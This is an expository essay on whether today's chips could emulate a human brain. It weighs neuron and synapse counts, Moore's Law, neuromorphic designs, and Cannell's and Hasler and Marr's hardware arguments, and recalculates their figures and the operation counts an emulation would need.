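# Whether existing chip technology is enough for brain emulation, or emulation must wait for Moore's Law

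## Brains, chips and the question in dispute

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to reproduce a brain in a computer so closely that the model behaves as the brain does, and for the same internal reasons. No one has done this for a human brain. One long-running dispute is whether engineers could emulate a human brain on machines built with today's chip-making processes or must wait for better transistors. Some writers expect emulation to require many more years of progress in chips. Others, following an argument from 2011, hold that existing chips were already dense and fast enough if arranged like a cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. In their view, the remaining task is to manufacture such designs at high density or to work out the cortex's wiring.

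### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the usual definitions of simulation and emulation, which go back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A model is a simulation if it produces the same outputs as its target when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever goes on inside it. It is an emulation if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. The level of detail is the finest biological features the model represents, which may be anything from simple spiking cells to single molecules.

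Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and may write convincingly in the diarist's voice. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. A diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the state of its writer's brain, so a great many different brains could have produced the same text.

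The definition leaves the level of detail open, and the hardware required depends on it. Simulating the electrical activity of neurons may be enough, or a faithful model may also need hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells or the state of individual proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a strictly empirical question that nobody has yet answered, so there is also no single answer to whether today's chips can emulate a brain. They propose some minimum standards. A model counts as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 percent of the brain's neurons, and a "minimal brain emulation" must also reach set levels on measures such as the accuracy of its wiring and the ability of its connections to change. A model that meets this minimum is a candidate, and how accurately it predicts the real brain is measured separately.

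In the hardware literature, "simulation" usually refers more loosely to any run of a neural network model on a computer. "Simulation run" is a clearer name for this, since the model may or may not be an emulation.

### Neurons, synapses and how many there are

A neuron is a cell that adds up incoming signals and, when the total passes a threshold, sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. A spike arriving at a synapse pushes the receiving neuron towards its own threshold or away from it. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience, so a model that omits these strengths loses much of what a brain has learned.

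The firing rate is the number of spikes a neuron sends per second. Neurons recorded in human patients often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at baseline, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during tasks. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, and it is the basic unit of work in a spiking model. The amount a computer must calculate therefore depends mostly on the number of synapses and the firing rate, and the memory it needs depends mostly on the number of synapses.

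Most papers put the number of neurons in the human brain at 86 billion. The figure comes from a 2009 study of four male brains, which turned the tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, counted the neuronal ones in small samples and scaled up. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, examined the uncertainty that comes from using only four brains. The sample's standard deviation was 8.1 billion, so the 95 percent margin of error on the mean is 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion, and the true average could lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same technique on five elderly women and found a mean of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals barely meet, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap. Lent (2025), who led the group behind the lower count, defended the higher one against criticism of its sample size in *Yes,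 the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, stressing how difficult research on post-mortem human brains is but advising caution in using the figure. The dispute matters little for hardware, because an error of a third in the neuron count changes the size of the machine by a third.

The distribution of these neurons matters more. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a small structure at the back of the brain, and only about 16 billion are in the cortex. Even the cortical figure is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. A machine that could run a complete cortex would hold roughly a fifth of the brain's neurons, far below the 90 percent threshold, so an argument that existing chips could hold a cortex covers only part of the brain.

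Synapses are where the real uncertainty lies. The usual range for the whole brain is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15), which works out at something like 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. Nobody has counted them all. Anatomists count synapses in a speck of tissue and multiply by volume, and the density they start from varies a good deal:

| Source of the figure | Tissue | Synapses per cubic millimetre |
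|---|---|---|
| Automated detection, reported by Zanichelli and colleagues | About 1 mm³ of human temporal cortex | About 150 million |
| Electron microscopy of small samples | Human entorhinal cortex, a region important for memory | About 410 million |
| Value assumed in a computer model | Whole human cortex | 660 million |

The middle figure comes from Plaza-Alonso, Cano-Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*. They reconstructed nearly 13,000 synapses in 63 blocks of tissue from three people. Together the blocks would fit in a cube about 30 micrometres on a side. The researchers excluded cell bodies and blood vessels, so the density of the tissue as a whole is somewhat lower. The highest figure is from *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, which assumes a constant density across the cortex because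 the model needs a value everywhere. Region, individual and counting method all contribute to the fourfold spread, but three figures are too few to separate their effects.

Another way to estimate the total number of synapses is to multiply the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, but the result can be off by a factor of two. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product because every synapse belongs to two cells. Halving is correct if "synapses per neuron" includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, but wrong if it includes only incoming ones.

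The most precise estimate, 164 trillion synapses give or take 17 percent, covers only the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex. If it is right, the lower end of the whole-brain range is too low. The upper end is still uncertain, and a tenfold uncertainty in the number of synapses means close to a tenfold uncertainty in the memory an emulation needs.

### Moore's Law and the layout of computers

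A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a modern chip holds billions of them. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It describes the industry's record and is not a law of physics. If the trend continues, waiting twenty years would bring ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many transistors on a chip.

In *As Moore's law nears its physical limits*, an article about the Stanford engineer Kwabena Boahen, Collins declared the law finished. As transistors shrink, the channel that carries electrons narrows towards a single lane and the transistors become unreliable; about 4 percent of the smallest are expected to fail. The article is some years old, and manufacturers have since moved to denser processes, though more slowly and at higher cost. The physical limit still exists, so any plan to wait for Moore's Law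 needs an estimate of how many doublings are left.

A related trend, Dennard scaling, ended earlier, in the mid-2000s. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion. The power a switching circuit uses is roughly its capacitance times the square of its voltage times its switching frequency. If every dimension and the voltage shrink by a factor k, capacitance falls by k, voltage squared falls by k², and the circuit can switch k times faster. Power per transistor then falls by k², as does its area, so each generation of chips could have more and faster transistors without running hotter per square millimetre. The trend ended when voltages could fall no further without too much current leaking through switches that were supposed to be off. Clock speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles per second.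 Since then, denser chips have had more transistors without the automatic gain in speed, and heat limits how many of them can run at full speed at once.

A further difficulty is that ordinary computers keep data in memory chips and do arithmetic in separate processors, so every number has to travel before the processor can use it. This is tolerable for much software, because a processor can fetch a number once and use it many times. But in a brain model, when a spike arrives at a synapse, the processor must look up that synapse's strength, do one or two additions with it and move on to another synapse elsewhere in memory. Engineers use the term "memory wall" for the limit set by how much data a processor can hold and fetch, rather than by how fast it calculates. Brains don't have this separation, since a synapse both stores a strength and applies it.

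Neuromorphic hardware copies this feature by arranging its circuits like neurons and synapses, with memory next to the computation. Boahen's designs also copy the way neurons mix analogue and digital signals. A neuron sums its inputs continuously, then fires a spike that is all or nothing, like a digital bit. He argues that this mix saves energy and lets a chip tolerate the failure of some of its parts, which would be useful if the smallest transistors are unreliable. Neuromorphic chips do not have to use analogue circuits; IBM's TrueNorth, for example, is fully digital. Boahen told Collins that his own machine, Neurogrid, would have been 20 times as efficient as TrueNorth with the same 28-nanometre transistors, but that is a designer's estimate for a version of his machine that nobody had built. He did not expect neuromorphic computers to replace ordinary ones, and thought they would be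 most useful in devices with very little power to spare, such as neural implants and drones.

### What "brain-level hardware" can mean

People who disagree about whether computers have matched the brain or are still decades away are often measuring different things. The easiest target is to perform as many operations per second as the brain's work would require. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, found 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible, and the largest supercomputer he considered, Japan's Fugaku, could already perform about 4 × 10^17, so existing hardware is sufficient by this measure. But Carlsmith was estimating the arithmetic needed to perform tasks as well as a brain does, by any method, and a system that equals a person at every task need not be an emulation of anyone. He also assumed that adequate memory and communication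 would be available. He notes that the arithmetic units sit idle without them, and he warns against using his figures to judge any particular computer.

For emulation, the more relevant measure is how large a brain model a machine can hold and how fast it can run it. The machine must store every neuron and synapse at the chosen level of detail and deliver every spike to the right place on time. In *Brain performance in TEPS*, AI Impacts tries to measure this delivery by rating the brain in traversed edges per second, a benchmark of how fast supercomputers send messages across large networks. Here the messages are spikes, which travel across synapses as the network's edges. AI Impacts treats the result as a lower bound on the communication that a model of connections and firing would need. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the links between processors, ahead of raw processing power,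 as the main hardware bottlenecks for models of mammalian brains.

Capacity is a stricter requirement than speed. There is no emulation unless the model fits in the machine, but nothing in the definition rules out a slow emulation. The common measure of speed is the real-time factor, the computing time divided by the biological time simulated. At a factor of 1 the model keeps pace with a living brain, and at 100 it takes 100 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. A high factor is a serious problem for a model that has to talk to people or control a body, and for anyone who wants to watch it learn over years.

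The most demanding standard is to do all this within a brain's volume and power. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives the volume as about 1,350 cubic centimetres and the power as 15 to 25 watts, which is less than 20 milliwatts per cubic centimetre. Fugaku fills a hall and draws tens of megawatts, on the order of a million times as much power as a brain. An emulation that missed this standard would be expensive and immobile, but still possible. Denser transistors and brain-like layouts would help more with this standard than with the others. Claims that the hardware is far off and claims that it came years ago can therefore both be true, if the first are about efficiency and the second about arithmetic.

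### Two ways to reverse engineer the wiring

The claim that only the wiring remains to be worked out is also ambiguous. Working out the wiring can mean copying one brain by mapping every synapse between its neurons, in what is called a connectome. It can also mean learning the general rules by which the cortex's cell types connect, then building a new cortex that follows them.

The Blue Brain Project used the rule-based approach to model a piece of rat cortex. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the project placed neurons of 60 shapes at the densities that experiments had reported, formed connections wherever the branches of two cells came close enough, and then pruned them until the number of synapses matched measurements. The model had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, and its spontaneous activity was comparable to that of living tissue. No rat ever had this exact wiring,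 and the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the result was a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense". Quite different settings of a model can also produce similar activity, so a good match does not show that the rules are right.

The general design may also be less uniform than the phrase suggests. Anatomists once assumed that the columns of cells that make up the cortex contain the same number of neurons in all mammals. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reviews later counts, which found that the density of neurons differs between species, cortical areas and layers. Even a perfect understanding of one column would therefore not be enough to reproduce the whole cortex.

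Whether an emulation must copy a particular brain or can start from a general design depends on its purpose. Preserving a particular person's memories requires a copy, because a general design does not contain them. Someone who wants a working human-like cortex, but not a specific person's, could in principle build a model from the design and let it learn as an infant does. This would avoid scanning an entire brain, but it would require a much better understanding of how the cortex develops and learns.

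The choice also affects the hardware. Carlsmith mentions a simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store all the model's synaptic strengths. He had the computer regenerate the model's anatomy at every time step instead. This works for wiring that follows from a rule, but no known rule would regenerate a copied brain's connections, so the machine would have to store every one.

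## The argument that existing chips are enough

In 2012, the essayist Gwern stated the case for waiting, which is that emulating a brain takes enormous computing power that chips will supply only with further progress along Moore's Law. In *To build a brain* (2012), the engineer Steve Furber of the University of Manchester estimated that simulating a human brain with traditional digital circuits would take a supercomputer a thousand times as powerful as the best then available, and the output of an entire nuclear power plant to run it. At the pace of Moore's Law, a thousandfold increase in computing power would take about twenty years.

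Furber's estimate is for traditional digital circuits. In a 2011 essay, Jacob Cannell argued that computers fall short because of how their transistors are arranged, rather than how many they have. If he is right, engineers could close the gap with the transistors they already have, without waiting for more.

### Cannell's argument

Cannell starts by assuming that engineers have a complete circuit-level understanding of the brain and a large research budget. He thought this understanding was fairly close for the neocortex, whose layered circuit repeats across its surface. The rest of the argument is about whether anyone could then build an emulation.

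Cannell treats intelligence as mainly a memory problem. To understand a new sentence, a brain must match the words against what it knows, which he puts at about 10^14 bits, and it does so in about a second. Neurons are slow, so the brain has time for only a few dozen steps per concept. An ordinary processor can reach only a tiny fraction of its memory in that many steps, whereas the cortex can use nearly all of its memory at once.

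Cannell also considers digital arithmetic wasteful for brain emulation. A high-precision multiplier may use hundreds of thousands of transistors to do work comparable to that of a single synapse. Accountants and physicists need that precision, but a mind mostly looks for patterns in noisy data, where many rough operations are more useful than a few exact ones.

Cannell therefore proposed building the synapses directly out of memristors, two-terminal devices whose resistance depends on their past input. A memristor can store a connection's strength and apply it to a signal. At the time, Hewlett-Packard expected to start selling dense, cheap memristor memory in 2013. Cannell didn't think size would be an obstacle, since chipmakers were already producing circuits with 32-nanometre features. The gap between neurons at a synapse is about 20 nanometres wide, and the whole synapse is several times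 larger. He estimated that one memristor for each of 10^14 synapses would amount to a couple of hundred terabytes of memory. Based on the price of flash memory, which was about $2 a gigabyte and falling, he expected this to cost around $200,000.

The last step in the argument is that the same circuit might run a million times faster in silicon, because neurons depend on chemical reactions that take about a millisecond, while silicon circuits switch billions of times a second. A subjective year would then pass every 30 seconds. Cannell saw that it would be difficult to carry signals between distant regions at that speed. He estimated this traffic at 100 gigabits a second in a living brain, which becomes 100 petabits a second at a million times the speed. He hoped that the optical links IBM and Intel were developing would eventually carry it, in a machine that might draw a megawatt and cost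 millions.

Cannell wanted to build a new mind from the general design of a cortex, rather than copy a person, and to raise it through a simulated childhood.

### Redoing the arithmetic

Several of these figures do not follow from the assumptions behind them.

| Quantity | Cannell's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for 10^14 synapses | A couple of hundred terabytes | 12.5 terabytes at one bit each, 100 at one byte |
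| Price at $2 a gigabyte | About $200,000 | $25,000 at one bit each, $200,000 at one byte |
| Traffic between regions, at the brain's own speed | 100 gigabits a second, later about 8 | About 11 to 230 gigabits a second |
| Power at a million times the brain's speed | About 1 megawatt | About 20 megawatts at the brain's own efficiency |

Cannell's figure of 200 terabytes depends on how much each memristor stores. At one bit each, 10^14 memristors hold 12.5 terabytes. They would need to hold two bytes each to reach 200 terabytes, but Cannell does not say that they do, and his price fits one byte each. The slip is fairly harmless, because the most precise estimate for the neocortex is 164 trillion synapses, which would fill 164 terabytes at one byte per synapse. His total is therefore about the right size for the synaptic strengths alone.

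The estimate leaves out the data on which neurons each synapse joins. Identifying one of the cortex's 16 billion neurons takes 34 bits, more than four times the one byte used for a synapse's strength. A chip can avoid storing these addresses if physical wires make the connections, but the wires need space. The $200,000 also covers only memory modules that store data. Arrays that compute with the data, circuits for the neurons and links between chips would all cost extra.

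When readers questioned his traffic figure, Cannell cut it to roughly 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) a second, about a twelfth of his first estimate. He assumed that 20 billion cortical neurons fire about once a second and that 5 percent of connections run between regions. The revision holds up if 5 percent of the *neurons* send signals to other regions. They would produce a billion spikes a second, and a spike timed to the nearest millisecond carries about 11 bits when neurons fire independently at that rate, for a total of about 11 gigabits a second. But if the 5 percent of connections are spread across all the neurons, every spike has to be sent to another region, and the total is nearer 230 gigabits a second.

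This hardly matters at the brain's speed, since one to three of the 100-gigabit network links that Cannell mentions could carry either amount. (Delivering spikes *within* each region is a separate and much larger job, which he leaves to the memristor arrays.) It becomes very important at a million times the brain's speed, and Cannell conceded that existing interconnect would probably limit the speed-up to between 100 and 1,000 times. He expected the first artificial cortices to run somewhere between real time and a few dozen times faster.

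Energy is also a problem for the million-fold machine. The brain uses 20 watts, so a machine that did the same work a million times faster, with the same energy per operation, would use 20 megawatts. A one-megawatt machine would have to be 20 times as efficient as the brain.

The chips of 2011 could not provide the million-fold speed-up, but two more modest conclusions still hold. The synaptic strengths of a cortex would fit in an affordable amount of memory, and the traffic between its regions is manageable at biological speed. These are the conclusions that matter for emulation, which does not need to be fast.

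### The objections

Some readers doubted the comparison between memristors and synapses. One pointed out that a memristor resembles a synapse that already has a neuron at each end, whereas a real connection has to grow towards its partner, and where it ends up is part of what the brain computes. Cannell replied that ordinary transistors and capacitors would do, though memristors might improve performance tenfold. About twelve years later he judged that memristors had been overhyped, though they were still in research. His argument doesn't depend on them, but they were the only specific component he had proposed. Without them, he claims only that some brain-like arrangement of ordinary circuits would work.

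Another exchange concerned wiring. On a flat chip, memory grows with the area, but the wires that connect it to a separate processor have to cross an edge, whose length grows only with the square root of the area. By this reasoning, a machine with 10^14 bits of memory could access about 10^7 of them per cycle, or one in ten million. Cannell concluded that chips would have to be stacked in three dimensions, which makes them harder to cool. A reader who worked on parallel computing disagreed, saying that the real shortage was of algorithms suited to existing networks and that some laboratories already had such algorithms. He had no published example, so his claim is hard to assess.

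The most damaging objection was that Cannell had skipped the hard parts. His estimates cover only building a fast artificial neuron, not building a cortex from such neurons, or reproducing a particular person's cortex and getting a mind running on it. This does not refute his claim about hardware, because he had assumed the necessary understanding at the outset. It does undercut his suggestion that such a machine could arrive in the near future, because his figures leave out the time needed to gain that understanding.

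The objection also casts some doubt on the hardware claim. Cannell thought the Blue Brain Project's model was far too detailed, like simulating a processor molecule by molecule just to learn what it calculates. A reader answered that molecular detail is irrelevant in a processor because people designed it that way. Evolution had no reason to separate important variables from unimportant ones, the reader argued, so we can't assume that a neuron's details can be left out. Cannell replied that detailed simulations are for finding out what a circuit does, and that engineers can then build a simpler one that does the same. He believed the cortex's basic operation was already known and amounted to roughly one low-precision multiplication and addition per synapse at each update. If he was wrong, one simple device per synapse is too few, and the count of 10^14 is a poor guide to the size of the machine.

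### Hasler and Marr's analogue roadmap

The engineers Hasler and Marr (2013) soon offered a much more specific design in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*. They concluded that a machine the size of the human brain was technically feasible with ordinary silicon, and that funding and manpower were more of an obstacle than the technology. Georgia Tech, their employer at the time, stressed in its announcement that digital machines of this size would need impractical amounts of electricity and that analogue circuits would need far less.

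Hasler and Marr's artificial synapse is a floating-gate transistor, the type of cell used in flash memory. Charge trapped on an insulated gate represents the synapse's strength. It controls how easily current flows through the transistor and stays there for years without power. When a spike arrives, the transistor passes a current that reflects the synapse's strength, and the currents from many synapses add up by flowing into the same wire. Circuits at the edge of the array can change the charge according to which of two neurons fired first, which gives a basic form of learning. One transistor therefore stores the strength, multiplies the input by it and adapts. Hasler and Marr doubted that memristors would do better, noting that the first working memristor array on a chip, announced in 2012, measured 30 by 30.

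The neurons are analogue too. Current through a transistor obeys physics similar to that of ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane that let charged atoms through. On a digital computer, modelling those channels with the standard Hodgkin–Huxley equations takes about 1,000 times as much calculation as modelling the simplest spiking neuron, but in analogue circuits each version takes six or seven transistors. If this holds at scale, it weakens the objection that biological detail would overwhelm the hardware, though only for electrical detail and not for hormones or molecular changes.

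To estimate the machine's size, Hasler and Marr started from about 8 neurons per square millimetre in a 350-nanometre process and assumed that density would rise with the square of the reduction in feature size. At 10 nanometres, this gives a little under 4 million neurons on a chip 2 centimetres square, which they rounded down to 3 million. They called for 300,000 chips, stacked 30 to a package, with 100 packages on each board. The resulting 100 boards, each 30 centimetres square and spaced 10 centimetres apart, would take up 0.9 cubic metres. They estimated that the silicon would cost about $20 million and that a comparable digital machine would need 10 to 20 million chips.

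The chip count doesn't match the calculation's target of 10^11 neurons, because 300,000 chips with 3 million neurons each hold nearly 10^12. The paper seems to treat 10^12 neurons with 1,000 synapses each as equivalent to 10^11 neurons with 10,000 each, since both come to 10^15 synapses. Either way, the machine is larger than necessary for a cortex. The neocortex has an estimated 164 trillion synapses, about a sixth of 10^15, which would require about 50,000 chips on 17 boards.

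Factories also could not have made the design in 2013. Flash makers were then producing 32-nanometre cells and had announced 19- and 15-nanometre ones. By the same square rule, a 32-nanometre version would need about ten times as many chips as the 10-nanometre version. So the roadmap did require waiting for a little over three doublings of Moore's Law, or about seven years, unless the builder would pay for a machine ten times the size.

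### Where the energy savings come from

Hasler and Marr measure computation in multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Their key assumption is that a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, do useful computing. In earlier experiments, Hasler's group had shown that silicon neurons with simple dendrites could pick out words in a stream of input, a task that speech-recognition software performs with many multiply-accumulates. They count a dendrite's computing as the number of digital operations needed to do the same work, about 10 million a second for a neuron with 1,000 synapses.

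The energy for each such operation is ½ × C × ΔV × V, where C is the capacitance at one point on the artificial dendrite, V is the supply voltage and ΔV is the voltage difference that drives the current, about 10 millivolts. With a capacitance of 10 femtofarads and a 2.5-volt supply, an operation takes about 1.25 × 10^-16 joules. Hasler and Marr believed that 32-bit digital arithmetic was levelling off at around 10^-10 joules, or 800,000 times as much. Digital chips have since come to use much less energy than that, so the gap is now smaller.

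Reducing the capacitance of analogue circuits saves energy but makes them less accurate, because thermal noise rises from about 2.5 percent of the signal at 10 femtofarads to 8 percent at 1. Manufacturing differences between transistors would add further errors, though engineers can correct most of these by adjusting the charge on the floating gates. Hasler and Marr argue that a brain-like machine should tolerate the noise because neurons function with similar levels of it.

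They do not give the finished machine's total power, but it can be estimated from their figures. Ten million operations a second for each of 10^12 neurons is 10^19 a second. They print a figure ten times higher, which does not match their own number per neuron. At their best projected efficiency, 4.5 × 10^16 operations per joule with the supply lowered to 180 millivolts, the arithmetic would take 220 watts, or 2,200 with the higher figure. An estimate based on 164 trillion synapses ranges from about 40 to 370 watts. A 100-watt cortex is therefore conceivable on their assumptions, but only at an efficiency they projected and had not demonstrated. Even that efficiency is well below the brain's by their reckoning, which makes Cannell's one-megawatt, million-fold machine seem even less likely.

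Communication could easily use up the savings. Sending a one-bit signal takes about 0.12 picojoules across a chip and about 31 picojoules to a neighbouring chip, while sending a spike's address across a board takes about 2,000. A machine that sent 10^12 spikes a second across its boards would use 2,000 watts for that traffic alone. If limited to one watt, it could send only 0.05 percent of them that way. To avoid this, Hasler and Marr rely on the fact that over 90 percent of cortical neurons connect to others nearby, and on an average firing rate of about one spike every two seconds. If neurons fired a hundred times as often, communication would take a hundred times as much power.

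Sending spikes across a board takes less power than you might expect from the cortex's neuron count. If each of its 16 billion neurons fired once a second, sending every spike across a board once would take only 32 watts. This estimate assumes 8-bit addresses, but real addresses would have to be longer, and the actual power also depends on how many destinations each spike has.

Copying a particular brain would also require loading its synaptic strengths into the chips. Hasler and Marr calculate that loading 10^15 synapses at 10 bits each would draw 10.4 kilowatts over 15 minutes or 109 watts over a day. This is practical occasionally but not routinely, which is why they insist on keeping each strength in the transistor that uses it.

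The engineers with the most detailed plan were confident about construction, but they thought the largest hurdle was probably identifying how neurobiology computes so efficiently and applying those methods. They called the rules by which spiking neurons with dendrites learn an open question. Cannell had assumed an answer to the problem they considered hardest.

### The argument as premises

Cannell's version of the argument and Hasler and Marr's differ in their components and speed, but both conclude that existing chips are enough and that only manufacture or reverse engineering remains. This conclusion depends on much the same claims in both versions. The first four claims below concern hardware. If conventional computers have inadequate memory or communication, the argument can still succeed through brain-like designs, but it then depends heavily on the third and fourth claims. A shortage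 of arithmetic or density would support Gwern's case for waiting, because better transistors would help. Ignorance of the cortex's wiring or function would not support it, because denser chips would not supply that knowledge.

1. Existing machines can perform as many operations as an emulation requires at the necessary level of detail.
2. They can also hold every synapse in memory and deliver every spike to the right place, at the speed of a living brain or tolerably close to it.
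3. Engineers already have working designs that put memory and computation together as the brain does, and can build a brain-sized machine by making more of them.
4. Existing manufacturing processes can pack artificial synapses and their wiring densely enough to keep the machine's size, power and cost within reason.
5. Researchers know how the cortex is wired, or can find out, either by mapping one brain or by learning the rules from which a new cortex could be built.
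6. They know enough about what neurons and synapses do, including how they learn, to turn that wiring into a model that behaves like a brain.

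## How much computation an emulation needs

The first premise, that existing machines can perform as many operations per second as an emulation requires, has no definite meaning until someone chooses a level of detail. Emulating a whole human brain might take 10^15 operations per second with a model that adds a number to a neuron's voltage each time a spike arrives, but 10^43 with a model that follows every molecule. These are usually floating-point operations, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers held to a fixed number of digits.

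### The roadmap's levels

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists eleven levels of detail and estimates the computing demands of eight. Each estimate is the number of things the model tracks, multiplied by the operations each one takes per time step and by the number of time steps per second.

| Level | What the model tracks | Number tracked | Operations per step | Steps per second | Operations per second |
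|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Links between groups of neurons | 10^13 | 1 | 100 | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | Synapses between individual neurons | 10^15 | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion channels in small segments of each neuron | 10^15 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Amounts of 100 small molecules in each segment | 10^18 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 |
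| Proteome | Amounts of 1,000 proteins and small molecules in each segment | 10^19 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^26 |
| Protein states | The states of the protein complexes | 10^20 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^27 |
| Protein distribution | The states and locations of the complexes | 10^21 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | The position and velocity of every molecule | 10^25 | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

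People who quote the roadmap usually give its range as 10^15 to 10^30, leaving out the last row, which isn't a practical target. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulations that follow individual atoms typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and at best a few microseconds, while an ion channel may take milliseconds to open. They expect these simulations to supply numbers for simpler models, and consider it unrealistic to run even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

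Two of the totals don't follow from the other figures in their rows. The spiking network total should be 10^19, as Carlsmith also noticed. For electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom give 1,000 operations per millisecond but multiply as though that were the number per step, and a step lasts a tenth of a millisecond. If the figure per millisecond is right, the total should be 10^21. They describe all their figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable", so a tenfold error in either row is not very surprising.

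The larger problem is choosing the row, because nobody has established which details of the brain an emulation needs. AI Impacts (2015) notes that participants in the workshop behind the roadmap thought the spiking, electrophysiology and metabolome levels most plausible, and the computing requirements for those three levels differ by a factor of ten million. This result comes from an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a workshop on brain emulation.

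### Counting the operations in a spiking model

A spiking model does two kinds of work. It processes each spike that arrives at a synapse, and it updates the voltage of each neuron at regular time steps, whether or not anything has arrived. The total is therefore

operations per second = (S × r × c) + (N × k ÷ Δt)

where S is the number of synapses, r is the mean firing rate, c is the number of operations per synaptic event, N is the number of neurons, k is the number of operations per neuron per step, and Δt is the length of a step in seconds.

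| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses (S) | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second (r) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Operations per synaptic event (c) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| *Work at synapses* | 10^13 | 3 × 10^15 | 10^18 |
| Neurons (N) | 86 billion | 86 billion | 86 billion |
| Operations per neuron per step (k) | 5 | 40 | 100 |
| Length of step (Δt) | 1 ms | 1 ms | 0.1 ms |
| *Work at neurons* | 4 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^15 | 9 × 10^16 |
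| **Total operations per second** | **4 × 10^14** | **6 × 10^15** | **10^18** |

The firing rates may look low next to the 0.5 to 4 spikes per second that electrodes record in patients because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith gives more weight to the brain's energy supply. He cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes and estimated the cortical average at 0.16. The high value of 10 is therefore generous.

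One operation per synaptic event is enough if a spike simply adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. In a living synapse, the current rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations to reproduce this. Carlsmith allows up to 100, partly to cover processes he may have missed. The values of 40 and 100 also leave some room for a rule that changes the synapse's strength, which a model needs to learn.

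In the low case, almost all the computation goes to updating neurons, because the computer updates each neuron's voltage 1,000 times a second, while the neuron receives only about 116 synaptic events in that time. An error in the synapse count therefore hardly changes the total, even though a brain has over a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. In the high case, synapses account for over 90 percent of the computation, so the total depends heavily on how many there are.

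All three totals assume event-driven simulation, in which the computer updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Many programs instead update every synapse at every time step. The middle case would then need 3 × 10^18 operations a second with steps of 1 millisecond, and ten times that with steps of 0.1 milliseconds. This choice accounts for most of the gap between the roadmap's spiking estimate and Carlsmith's lower ones. The estimates cover the same brain at the same level of detail, but the roadmap counts a thousand updates per synapse per second, nearly all of them at steps when no spike has arrived.

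Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven simulation to reduce the computation for a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude, despite two drawbacks they point out. In a dense, active network, keeping track of a huge number of simultaneous events could take as much computation as the method saves. Most software for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI models) also has little support for event-driven simulation.

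### Adding ion channels and dendrites

The Hodgkin–Huxley equations replace the fixed threshold of the simplest neuron model with ion channels, whose currents produce the spike. In a 2004 count that Carlsmith cites, Izhikevich found that they take about 120 operations per neuron for each tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million a second. For 86 billion neurons, the total is about 10^17 operations a second.

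That figure treats each neuron as one point with one voltage. Dendrites are long and thin, however, and the voltage at the tip of a branch can differ from the voltage in the cell body. Multi-compartment models divide the neuron into segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and calculate the current that flows between neighbours. The computation grows in proportion to the number of segments:

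- With 5 compartments per neuron, the total is about 5 × 10^17 operations a second.
- With 100, it is about 10^19.
- With 10,000, it is about 10^21.

The roadmap reaches 10^22 by assuming 10^15 compartments, or 10,000 for each of its 10^11 neurons, and roughly eight times as many operations per compartment. How finely a modeller has to divide the dendrites therefore matters much more than the ion channels, which alone don't make a model infeasible. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments per neuron are thought to be enough in many situations, such as capturing how signals pass between the cell body and the dendrites, but highly detailed models could need hundreds.

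Their own estimates follow a method that Skocik and Long used in 2014, which is to count the arithmetic operations that each type of model requires. They combine those counts with Izhikevich's:

| Neuron model | What it represents | Operations per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One leaking voltage with a fixed threshold | 4–40 |
| Izhikevich | A voltage and a recovery variable, which together can produce bursts and other firing patterns | 10–40 if run coarsely, hundreds or thousands if run accurately |
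| Hodgkin–Huxley | Separate sodium, potassium and leak currents | A few hundred to well over 1,000 |

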